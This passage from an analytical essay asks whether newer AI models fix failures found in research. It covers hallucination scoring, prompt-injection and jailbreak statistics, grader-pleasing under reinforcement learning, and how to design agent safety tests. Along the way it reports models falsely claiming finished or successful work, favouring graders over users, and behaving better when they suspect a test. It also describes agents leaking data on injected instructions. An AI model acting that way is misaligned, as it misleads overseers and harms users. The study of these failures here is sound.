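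Readers, however, care about how old the model is now. Assuming that undated tests took place on the day of publication, the median gap rises to 14.84 points. This is roughly the gap when a paper comes out, and it grows with every new model release. So people who complain that a study used old models are often right that the models are old, even if the researchers chose reasonable ones when they started.

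But the audit doesn't show that a newer model would reverse any finding, and one of its results is slight evidence against blaming old models for negative conclusions. If old models were the cause, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was −0.29 points (95% interval −0.79 to 0.20), which is in the opposite direction but not clearly different from zero. This evidence is weak because the papers used different tasks, and those with negative conclusions may have used harder ones.

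The wording of a conclusion is often a bigger problem than the age of the model. The finding that GPT-4o mini misdiagnosed certain patients stays true when newer models come out, but the claim that "AI can't diagnose patients" may have been false when it was written. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts generalize about AI as a class, and the odds of doing so rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

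### "The next model will fix it"

For years, developers have been telling other companies to count on better models. In April 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman advised startups to assume that models would improve drastically with each release, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*. He thought 95% of them should plan this way, and warned that OpenAI would "steamroll" those that didn't.

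Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, gave similar advice in Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* (February 2026). He said that Anthropic builds for the model of six months from now, and told founders to look for things that models are still bad at, because models will get good at them. In April, *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else*, in Lenny's Newsletter, summarised the advice of Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, as building products that don't yet fully work, so that they are ready when the next model can make them work.

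Discounting a failure because models improve makes sense as business advice. A company that spends half a year working around a model's weakness may find that the next model doesn't have it. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial software company Ramp, says in Anthropic's *Building for the model that doesn't exist yet* that his engineers have repeatedly removed scaffolding that newer models made unnecessary. His advice for something that isn't working now is to trust that it will and "just ship it and wait".

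Ramp is willing to wait for models to improve because it has already limited the damage their failures can do. In the same interview, Sengottuvelu also says that the product has to work today or Ramp won't have a business, and that his team looks for tasks where even the worst bug would do very little damage. For a large piece of code that Claude Fable wrote and he hadn't read, the team chose an internal testing system and ran the new code alongside the existing version for weeks. His colleague Austin Ray adds that agents need hard limits on what they can reach.

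### What the forecast takes for granted

It is reasonable to count on a future model to fix a failure only if the current model fails because it lacks an ability that training will provide. A retest must also be able to reveal the failure if it persists, and the failure must do little harm in the meantime.

Failures often have causes other than lack of ability. In Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 large, loosely specified tasks. The model regularly skipped the tricky parts and then claimed to have finished. When he asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it hadn't. Since it could already tell that the work was incomplete, a smarter model wouldn't necessarily report this, and might just write a more convincing report. In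 many of his examples, though, Greenblatt can't tell how much of the problem is due to lack of ability and how much to misalignment.

Developers can fix this kind of failure too. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that fairly simple changes to training nearly eliminated one type of misbehaviour in the company's tests. But the reason to expect a fix is then that somebody is working on the problem, which is a much more specific claim than "models improve". Anyone relying on that claim should at least check that the developer agrees there is a problem.

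Training also improves some abilities faster than others. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. These forecasts are for tasks as hard for the future model as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which is a stricter test than repeating the old tasks. He still thought that similar misbehaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it. Leike, who is much more optimistic overall, reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though his team's research on supervising capable models focused on them for much of 2025. Since both single out this kind of task despite their different outlooks, it would be unwise to assume that failures on it will soon be fixed.

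Discounting a failure also requires that someone would notice if the fix didn't work. Suppose a new model has a 70% chance of having fixed a problem, and a retest never reports a problem that has been fixed. If the retest would catch a remaining problem 80% of the time, a clean result raises the chance that the problem is gone to 92%. If it would catch one only 30% of the time, a clean result raises that chance to just 77%, little higher than before the retest.

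Ray, at Ramp, thinks it isn't worth paying AI reviewers to look for mistakes that smarter models no longer make. That saves money, but reviewers may not notice if a later model starts making those mistakes again. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if he hadn't told them to look for it, and that runs with cheating could look better than honest ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes a worse case, in which a system is so much smarter than its overseers that its faults are too subtle for them to catch, but argues that current models haven't reached that point.

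### A fix that is 70% likely

Even a good forecast of a fix doesn't prevent the harm that happens before the fix. Suppose a shop uses a model to handle 1,000 refund requests a day, and the model gets 2% of them wrong, or 20 a day. There is a 70% chance that a new model will fix the problem in exactly six months. Otherwise, the problem will last at least another six months. The table uses a 360-day year.

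| Situation | Expected mistakes in a year |
|---|---|
| No fix | 7,200 |
| 70% chance of a fix after six months | 4,680 |
| 70% chance of a fix, but the shop takes three more months to switch | 5,940 |
| Certain fix after six months | 3,600 |

The 70% chance of a fix reduces the expected number of mistakes by only 35%, because the first 3,600 happen whether or not the fix comes. If the shop is slow to switch models, the reduction is even smaller.

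Now suppose each mistake costs $50, and the shop can pay staff $60,000 to check the answers for six months and catch 90% of the mistakes. That saves $162,000, so it is worth doing even if the fix is certain to arrive on time. The forecast matters much more for a permanent workaround that costs $200,000 and also catches 90% of the mistakes. If no fix were coming, the workaround would save $324,000 over the year. If the fix were certain, it would save only $162,000, so the shop should wait. If the fix has a 70% chance of arriving on time, the expected saving is about $211,000, so the workaround barely pays for itself.

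This is roughly what Ramp does when it throws away scaffolding but keeps its access controls. It also shows why the advice doesn't carry over to a hospital, where a 70% chance of a fix in July doesn't help a patient who gets a dangerous dose in March.

The forecast should also change if the model still fails in July. Suppose the problem is either an easy one that each new model has a 90% chance of fixing, or a hard one that each has only a 10% chance of fixing. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of a fix must be 75% sure that the problem is easy. After one missed fix, that confidence should drop to 25%, and the chance that the following model fixes the problem should drop to 30%. People who stay just as confident in the next model after every miss are ignoring this evidence.

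### Leaving alignment to a later model

Some developers plan to rely on later models to solve a far bigger problem, which is how to supervise models much more capable than people. People can supervise current models largely because they can read and understand what the models produce, and that may not remain true. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to solve this problem within four years. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI that can do alignment research at about human level, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. The team has since disbanded, and the four years end in mid-2027.

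Leike still favours a version of this plan. He argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, and don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks the problem is solvable but warns that it hasn't been solved. His reasons for optimism are that researchers could follow the work of a human-level model in their own field, and that Claude already does much of the routine work, including writing almost all of the research code.

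Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether language models could help align themselves. In August, Anthropic reported early signs that AI could soon take over the part of training that shapes a model's alignment. It also acknowledged that its tests were only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it hadn't checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

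The plan depends on the same assumptions as the business advice, and they are much shakier here. Greenblatt saw models oversell their work on hard-to-check tasks, and alignment research includes tasks of that kind. Retesting would also be difficult. Alignment researchers told a reporter for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that they had no standard test of whether an AI system is ready for this work. The article also warns that models could pass their blind spots on to the models they help to build. A reader's reply to Leike's essay adds that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

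Waiting is also more dangerous with an alignment problem than with the shop's refund model. The refund model would keep making 20 mistakes a day, while an alignment problem could become more harmful because developers keep making models more powerful. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, points out that AI systems capable enough to help meaningfully with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so people would need substantial progress on alignment before they could use them safely.

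Greenblatt defends the approach by arguing that there are no better options if progress speeds up. That may be a good reason to try the approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach will work, or a reason to worry less about the failures of current models.

### Two ways to misread a failure

People can discount failures too quickly, or wrongly treat every failure as permanent. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) discusses both mistakes for social scientists who use language models in their research. It lists four possible causes of a failure and suggests a response to each. The last column of the table adds what each cause implies for someone waiting for a newer model.

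| Cause | Suggested response | Would a newer model help? |
|---|---|---|
| No language model can do the task | Use a different kind of tool | Only if it can do something no earlier model could |
| This particular model can't do it | Try other models of different sizes and families | Probably, and a good enough one may already exist |
| The model's alignment training gets in the way | Reword the request, switch models or fine-tune | Only if its developer trained it differently |
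| The prompt is poor | Revise the prompt and test it carefully | Perhaps, if the new model needs less careful instructions |

Overinterpretation means taking a shallow problem, such as a bad prompt, as proof of a deep one, such as a limit of all language models. Argyle and colleagues say that nobody should claim such a limit without convincingly ruling out the other causes. This is hard to do even with care. In April 2025 they gave complex reasoning and logic as an example of something current language models struggled with, and 18 months later OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. (They did add that new tools might change what was possible.)

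In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, first posted in 2021, before ChatGPT, and published in 2022, Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argued that researchers tired of hype had started to exaggerate how badly language systems failed. He called this "underclaiming" and thought it came partly from citing old results as if they described current systems. For example, later papers kept citing a 2017 study that fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding a distracting sentence to the text, even after much stronger systems had replaced the ones it tested. Bowman worried that underclaiming would make researchers less credible when they warned about real harms, and leave people unprepared for more powerful systems.

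The opposite mistake, underinterpretation, is to treat a deep problem as a shallow one. Argyle and colleagues worry mainly about wasted effort, such as when a team keeps rewriting prompts for a model that will never do the task. The damage can be worse when the person making the mistake is defending a product, because they can easily answer almost any bad result with "you used the wrong prompt" or "you used an old model." These replies are sometimes true, so the only way to check them is to try a better prompt or a newer model.

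Readers can't tell which mistake someone is making if the original paper leaves out the details. Argyle and colleagues want papers to report at least the model, how the researchers accessed it, all its settings, the date and the full text of the prompts. They also want researchers to publish failures so other teams don't repeat them.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items, which would take about two sentences in most papers, are the exact model version, the level of AI capability the paper claims to describe, and whether reasoning was on, if the model had that option. The test date deserves the same priority, because missing dates are the main reason the audit's own estimate is so uncertain. These details can't show whether a newer model would do better, but another team can use them to rerun the same test.

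### If outside studies are always late

Julia Powles, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks peer-reviewed studies are needed, however slow. She told Axios that the only checks on AI development are internal to the companies, and that this has made the industry reckless. That overstates it a little, because groups such as METR and AISI also test models, but she is right about the danger of ignoring slow research. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, while a careful study can take a year. If companies could always answer that the tested model is out of date, they could dismiss every such study without looking at its results.

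Outside criticism is also one reason models improve. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that AI companies spend their time producing models that respond to observed problems. A failure may be missing from the next model because researchers published it and the developer took it seriously. Someone who discounts a study because the failure it reports will soon be fixed may be overlooking the study's role in the fix.

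Prasad's complaint about slow journals is still fair. A study of a two-year-old model is a weak check on the model people use today, even if the researchers were completely independent. Faster publication would help, and so would tests that others can easily rerun. With a fixed set of questions and an automatic grader, a company could test its new model in an afternoon and publish the score. The Oxford study would take longer to repeat because it needs new participants, but a company that says it has solved the problem can usually afford to recruit them. Until somebody repeats the study, the old result is weaker evidence than it was, but it may still be the best available.

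## Which failures have later models fixed, and which have lasted?

Later models have fixed some failures but not others, so anyone who expects the next model to fix a failure can check what happened to similar ones. Much depends on why the models failed. A model may lack the ability to do the task. Its training, or the tests its developer cares about, may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Someone may be attacking it. Or the behaviour may become more common as models get more capable or train for longer.

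If the cause matters this much, failures caused by a lack of ability should decrease with each generation, even if nobody works on them specifically. A failure that training rewards should last until developers change the reward. Resistance to attacks should improve but never be complete, because attackers improve too. A behaviour that grows with ability should get worse unless developers act against it.

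Some failures have little to do with the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 705 failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. It traced 45.7% to the surrounding software and hardware and another 25.4% to the users' settings. A smarter model would still crash on a computer with too little memory. People mostly go to GitHub to report crashes rather than wrong answers, so these shares don't describe AI failures in general.

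### Errors that shrink as models improve

ProbeLLM is a program that searches for a model's mistakes. It starts with questions from existing benchmarks, then another model writes new ones, either on topics the search hasn't covered or as small variations on earlier questions. The program checks the answers using web searches and code, and focuses more on areas where the tested model keeps failing. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran it on successive models from two developers.

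| Model | Date | Average error rate | Groups of related failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 81% | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | May 2024 | 78% | 20 |
| Ministral-8B | October 2024 | 74% | 19 |
| Ministral-3-8B | December 2025 | 57% | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |

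The Mistral models are all about the same size, so the fall from 81% to 57% must come from better training or design. The real improvement is probably larger in both families, because the program searches for each model's own weaknesses and so gives stronger models harder questions. For the same reason, the table does not show that GPT-5.2 gets 29% of ordinary questions wrong. Human reviewers also judged that about 6% of the program's answer keys were wrong, which matters more for a model with a 29% error rate than for one with 75%.

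Huang and colleagues conclude that newer OpenAI models are eliminating entire categories of failure. The Mistral models don't show this pattern. The newest makes far fewer mistakes than the oldest, but its mistakes still fall into 16 groups. Even for OpenAI, the number of groups may have fallen from 16 to 5 partly because there were fewer mistakes to group.

Error rates also fell more on questions derived from a coding benchmark than on those derived from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 80% to 25% on the first group and from 67% to 41% on the second. In the Mistral family, it fell from 82% to 49% and from 82% to 60%, respectively. This fits the sorting by cause, because writing code depends mostly on ability, while a model can learn popular misconceptions from what people write.

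### A problem that no model could solve

In August 2025, Frieder and Hart (2025), in *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, reported that 16 leading models had all failed on one piece of algebra. The problem concerns two operations, *x* and *y*, that obey the rules

*xy*² = *y*³*x* and *yx*² = *x*³*y*

The solver has to prove that both operations do nothing. The proof is short and needs only clever manipulation of symbols, and it had been online since 2017. Sixty visitors to Tsumura's website said they had solved the problem. The models made various mistakes. OpenAI's o3, for example, correctly found that *xy*²*x*⁻¹ equals *y*³, then assumed without proof that *xyx*⁻¹ must also be a power of *y*.

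Each model got one attempt. Frieder and Hart defend this by arguing that an ordinary user wants a model that is right most of the time. We can infer very little about a single model from one failure, but more about the group from sixteen failures in a row. If all the models had the same chance of success, it was probably below about 17%.

Frieder and Hart expected developers to adapt their models to the problem soon, and also expected people to find others like it. The follow-up, *No LLM Aced Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, found that none of 31 models from 2025 and 2026 could solve it "stably". So the failure has lasted longer than Frieder and Hart expected. But saying that no model "aced" the problem is a weaker claim than saying that none "solved" it, because it leaves room for models that get it right some of the time.

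The failure was also unusual. The problem came from a search through more than 300 problems in the same branch of algebra, few of which were as hard for a range of models. So it is good evidence that models' mathematical ability is uneven, but poor evidence of a general limit.

Models have solved other problems faster. The Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had curated one for about 20 years when a model solved it in March 2026. NDTV quotes him calling the solution "very nice, clean" and almost human. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* covers eleven independent attempts by a language model, only one of which gave the right answer. A tester who allowed one attempt would most likely have concluded that AI couldn't solve the problem.

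*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Balakin, Waller and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions with known answers that 49 mathematicians put together in spring 2026. Five models tried each question once, and three of them then tried each question 20 times. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2026), this left 16 questions unsolved. Two models that reason for longer then got three tries each and solved 14 of the 16.

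In the Leipzig count, existing models left only two questions unsolved once they were given more than one attempt. A study that gave last year's model one attempt and this year's model twenty could therefore make the effect of extra attempts look like progress between models. The Leipzig count also treats a question as solved if one answer is right among dozens of wrong ones. A mathematician who didn't already know the answer would have to work out which one to believe.

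### Altman's forecast about false answers

In June 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI would get hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that chatbots produce, to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that by then "we won't still talk about these". O'Brien (2023) reported this in a Fortune article about experts who doubted that anyone could eliminate hallucinations. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable".

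Altman's two years ended in June 2025, and people were still talking about hallucinations. That month, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) described a US health department report that cited nonexistent studies and a newspaper's summer reading list that included invented books. A database of court cases involving hallucinated evidence had gained more than 30 entries in May. It is harder to judge whether models were in a "much, much better place", because Altman didn't say how to measure that.

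Measured rates have fallen a lot since then, though not in every release.

| What the test counts | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest hallucination rate of any model on AA-Omniscience | 28% (Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026) |
| Hallucinations in OpenAI's own testing | 12.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 4.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Responses with a major error, with GPT-5's reasoning on | 7.3% (GPT-5), then 8.8% (GPT-5.1) | 5.8% (GPT-5.2) |

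The figures in the top row come from Artificial Analysis (2025) and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the middle row from The Next Web (2026), and the bottom row from Aigazine's summary of an OpenAI system card. The rows measure different things, so they can't be combined into one trend. Aigazine presents GPT-5.2 as an improvement of roughly 30 to 40 percent, which is right relative to GPT-5.1. But responses with a major error were only about 21% less common than with GPT-5, because they had become more common with GPT-5.1.

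Altman was therefore too optimistic about the date but roughly right about the direction. Bender's claim that the problem "isn't fixable" looks too strong given how much it has shrunk, but her prediction that the remaining errors would be more obscure and harder for readers to notice has held up well. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that obvious hallucinations might be rarer but that users were still failing to notice convincing false answers. One of its examples is a book about AI and truth that contained invented or misattributed quotations.

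### Why tests can reward guessing

A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday can say so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess instead because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can raise the model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 10 right.

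| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with one point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Bluffer | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

Without a penalty, the bluffer wins by ten points, and a developer who trains models to climb that leaderboard will end up with bluffers. With the penalty, it loses by 20. In general, if a model has a chance *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score from guessing is

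*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of one point, the chance of being right must be above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, above 75%. A hospital might want a much higher penalty than someone looking for quiz ideas.

Kalai and colleagues also explain where the false statements come from. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, like a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a model fresh from this stage will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Better reasoning wouldn't help with those, but later training can teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

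Their remedy is to change how the main benchmarks score answers instead of adding more special tests for hallucination. AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions in fields such as law and medicine, shows how much the choice of score matters. Its net score takes a point off for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the answers that weren't correct:

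wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have got about 22% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of only 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right but had a lower net score because, when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

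A low hallucination rate can mislead in the other direction, because a model that refused to answer every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score wasn't in the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

These results support Kalai and colleagues' claim that knowledge and guessing are separate problems, but they don't prove that scoring caused the guessing. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, gave Axios a commercial explanation: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." Developers may prefer a chatbot that always answers, whatever the benchmarks reward. Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, so the 28% and 4% figures aren't directly comparable.

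Models can also claim success when they should admit a problem. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) gave models pairs of engineering problems, one solvable and one with a flaw that made it impossible. Models sometimes noticed the flaw and still claimed success, so this failure isn't purely a lack of ability. Some model lines have quickly become better at noticing the flaws. On 15 of 30 impossible problems, Claude Opus 5 recognised the flaw and Opus 4.8 missed it, while Opus 4.8 never recognised a flaw that Opus 5 missed. Sonnet 5.5 had a similar lead over Sonnet 5. GPT-6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because GPT-5.6 Sol had left little room for improvement.

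### Attackers who adapt

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act for the attacker instead of its user. In both cases, the attacker can see what works and try again.

In 2025, AI agents were clearly vulnerable to prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 worked, which is only about 3%, but an attacker needs just one success. When the researchers turned the best attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

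Published defences also did badly against attackers who adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates reported in the original tests were near zero for most of them.

Newer models respond more safely to difficult requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, both on requests from real users and on requests from people hired to attack the model. It does this without refusing harmless requests more often, which matters because a model can easily look safe by refusing everything.

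Sol refused 59% of harmful hacking requests and Astra refused 91.5%, which gives a rough idea of how much protection refusals provide. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 5 tries for a 90% chance of getting past Sol and about 26 for the same chance with Astra. That is a real improvement, especially if other safeguards notice the failed attempts and block the account, but an attacker could still make 26 attempts in an afternoon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer.

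Developers no longer promise a complete fix for prompt injection. Anthropic offers no guarantee against it, and in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI compared it to scams and social engineering and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. A company that plans to give an agent access to its email should therefore limit what the agent can do if an attack succeeds, rather than wait for a model that resists every attack.

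### Models that learn to please the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards a model when a grader scores its work highly. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what users want, but it could instead learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. These usually lead to the same behavior, so ordinary tests can't show which one the model has learned.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked which one it did. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

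This is better evidence than a comparison of two released models, which usually differ in size, data and much else. Here the main difference was how long the same model had trained. Even if a later version was better at using the beliefs it was taught, that alone wouldn't explain why it favoured the grader over the users. Still, this was one run of one model family, and developers do give the models they release safety training. So the result shows that more training can make this failure worse, but not that it does so in the models people use.

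*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 rounds. If the rounds all use the same ten tasks, the model gets 100 rounds on each and can learn a separate method for every one. If each round uses a different task, a method that works on only one task is rewarded at most once. A habit of working out what the grader will reward could succeed every time, but so could a habit of honestly trying to do the task. Which habit the model learns would depend on how often the grader rewards something other than good work.

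If the prediction holds in full-scale training, it will be a problem for developers, because training on more varied tasks is also a natural way to make a model more generally useful. OpenAI already watches for one symptom, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a section on this behavior.

Later models don't always cheat more, though. On Gray Swan's tracker, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Opus 5. In the UK institute's simulations, however, the later Claude models that attacked outsiders less also suspected more often that they were being tested. A model that has learned to please graders is likely to behave well when it thinks a grader is watching, so a falling rate of misbehavior in tests is weaker evidence of improvement than a falling rate of algebra errors.

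### Can capability scores predict which failures will last?

*Safetywashing* (2024) offers one possible way to predict which failures general progress will fix. In it, Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, using the combination that captured the most variation between models. They then calculated how well the models' ranking by capability agreed with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

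For *n* models without ties, that rank correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If five models come in the same order except that two neighbours swap places, it is 0.9.

Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. The same correlation could also serve as a rough forecast. A failure that shrinks as capability rises will probably keep shrinking without special effort, one that is unrelated to capability probably needs specific work, and one that grows with capability needs it urgently.

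Later results suggest that such a forecast might help with prompt injection and cheating. Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between an agent's capability and its resistance to prompt injection, which fits the slow progress against attackers. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. There was therefore little reason to expect general progress to fix either problem.

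Forecasts of whether better models will give fewer false answers can go badly wrong. In the 2024 study, TruthfulQA scores followed capability closely, which would have suggested that better models would mostly fix the problem by themselves. But on AA-Omniscience, the most accurate model in October 2026 still gave a wrong answer in about two thirds of the cases where it didn't give a right one. Command A+, a less prominent model, did so in 14%, the third-lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis lists. Two tests that both seem to measure truthfulness can therefore lead to opposite forecasts, because one mostly measures what a model knows and the other measures whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know.

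A weak correlation doesn't mean that a failure will last, either. The lowest hallucination rate fell from 28% to 4% in under a year, probably because some developers worked on reducing it. The correlation is based on existing models, so it doesn't reflect later changes in how companies train them. It is most informative about failures that nobody is trying to fix, but outsiders often can't tell which those are.

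## What does a rigorous test require?

Suppose a software company has to decide whether it is safe to let a coding agent work in its files. A public benchmark score won't answer that question, because nobody designed the benchmark for those files. The company needs its own test, and much of the work comes before the agent does anything.

### From "safe" to a claim that can fail

Nobody can test the claim that an agent "is safe", because no result would clearly contradict it. A testable claim might be that this version of the agent leaks, damages or wrongly changes files in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of a company's ordinary programming jobs, when it has the same permissions it will have in actual use. Ten leaks in 30,000 such jobs would refute that.

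The company also has to define what counts as a failure. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's policies or controls. This leaves out anything an attacker told the agent to do. A company that used this definition would not count an agent that followed an instruction hidden in a file and emailed the customer list to a stranger. The agencies have good reason to single out agents that go wrong by themselves, but the company should count both kinds of failure because either can leak the list.

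An agent that refused every job would pass this test, so the company needs a second claim, about usefulness. Suppose its current agent completes 90% of jobs, and the company wants to know whether the new one completes 92%.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. A test called "file safety" might measure something else. For example, an agent could pass because it was too weak to find the sensitive files, and a stronger agent with the same habits would fail.

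*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded how the subject being tested was defined, how the tasks were chosen and how the conclusions were supported.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
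| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Picked at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", and nearly every paper had at least one weakness. These figures depend partly on judgement, since two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (an average of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that AI companies publish without peer review, so it can't show whether those tests are any better.

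Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward ones. Similarly, testing the coding agent on tidy public projects wouldn't predict how it will handle a 15-year-old billing system.

The company should therefore draw jobs at random from its own recent work. It should also add cases of rare but dangerous situations, such as a password left in a file, and report those separately so that they don't distort the overall rate. The jobs must be ones the agent's developer can't have trained on. For the same reason, a NIST programme launched in July 2026 grades models on data that only NIST provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

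### Fixing the rules in advance

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, so it doesn't meet the company's limit. It still has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 jobs without a failure. Now suppose the team blames each failure on a bug in the test, makes a small repair and starts again. The agent has a 40% chance of completing all 30,000 jobs without a failure at least once in ten attempts.

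The team may honestly believe in every one of those bugs, and some may be real. To prevent this, it should write down the pass mark, the number of runs and what a failure would mean before it sees any results. It should also name the person who decides whether a failure was the test's fault, and count the failure until that person has decided. Researchers call this preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, takes this unusually far by recommending that evaluators review and approve even a draft report of the results before they start work on the model.

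The company will still need to experiment with prompts and tools, since a poor set-up can hide what the agent can do. It should do this on jobs that are not in the final test. The International Network suggests using 2 to 5 items for first experiments, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. This split is sensible for a small benchmark but uses more tuning jobs than necessary for a large one. At those percentages, a final test with 3,200 jobs would need a collection of at least 10,700, and the Network notes that the size of the tuning set matters more than its percentage.

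The company should do the final runs with the settings its programmers will use, because the claim is about ordinary work. It should record the exact model version and the provider, since two providers can serve the same model with different limits on how much text it can read. A few trial runs can show whether the provider is serving a degraded copy.

### Would the grader notice a leak?

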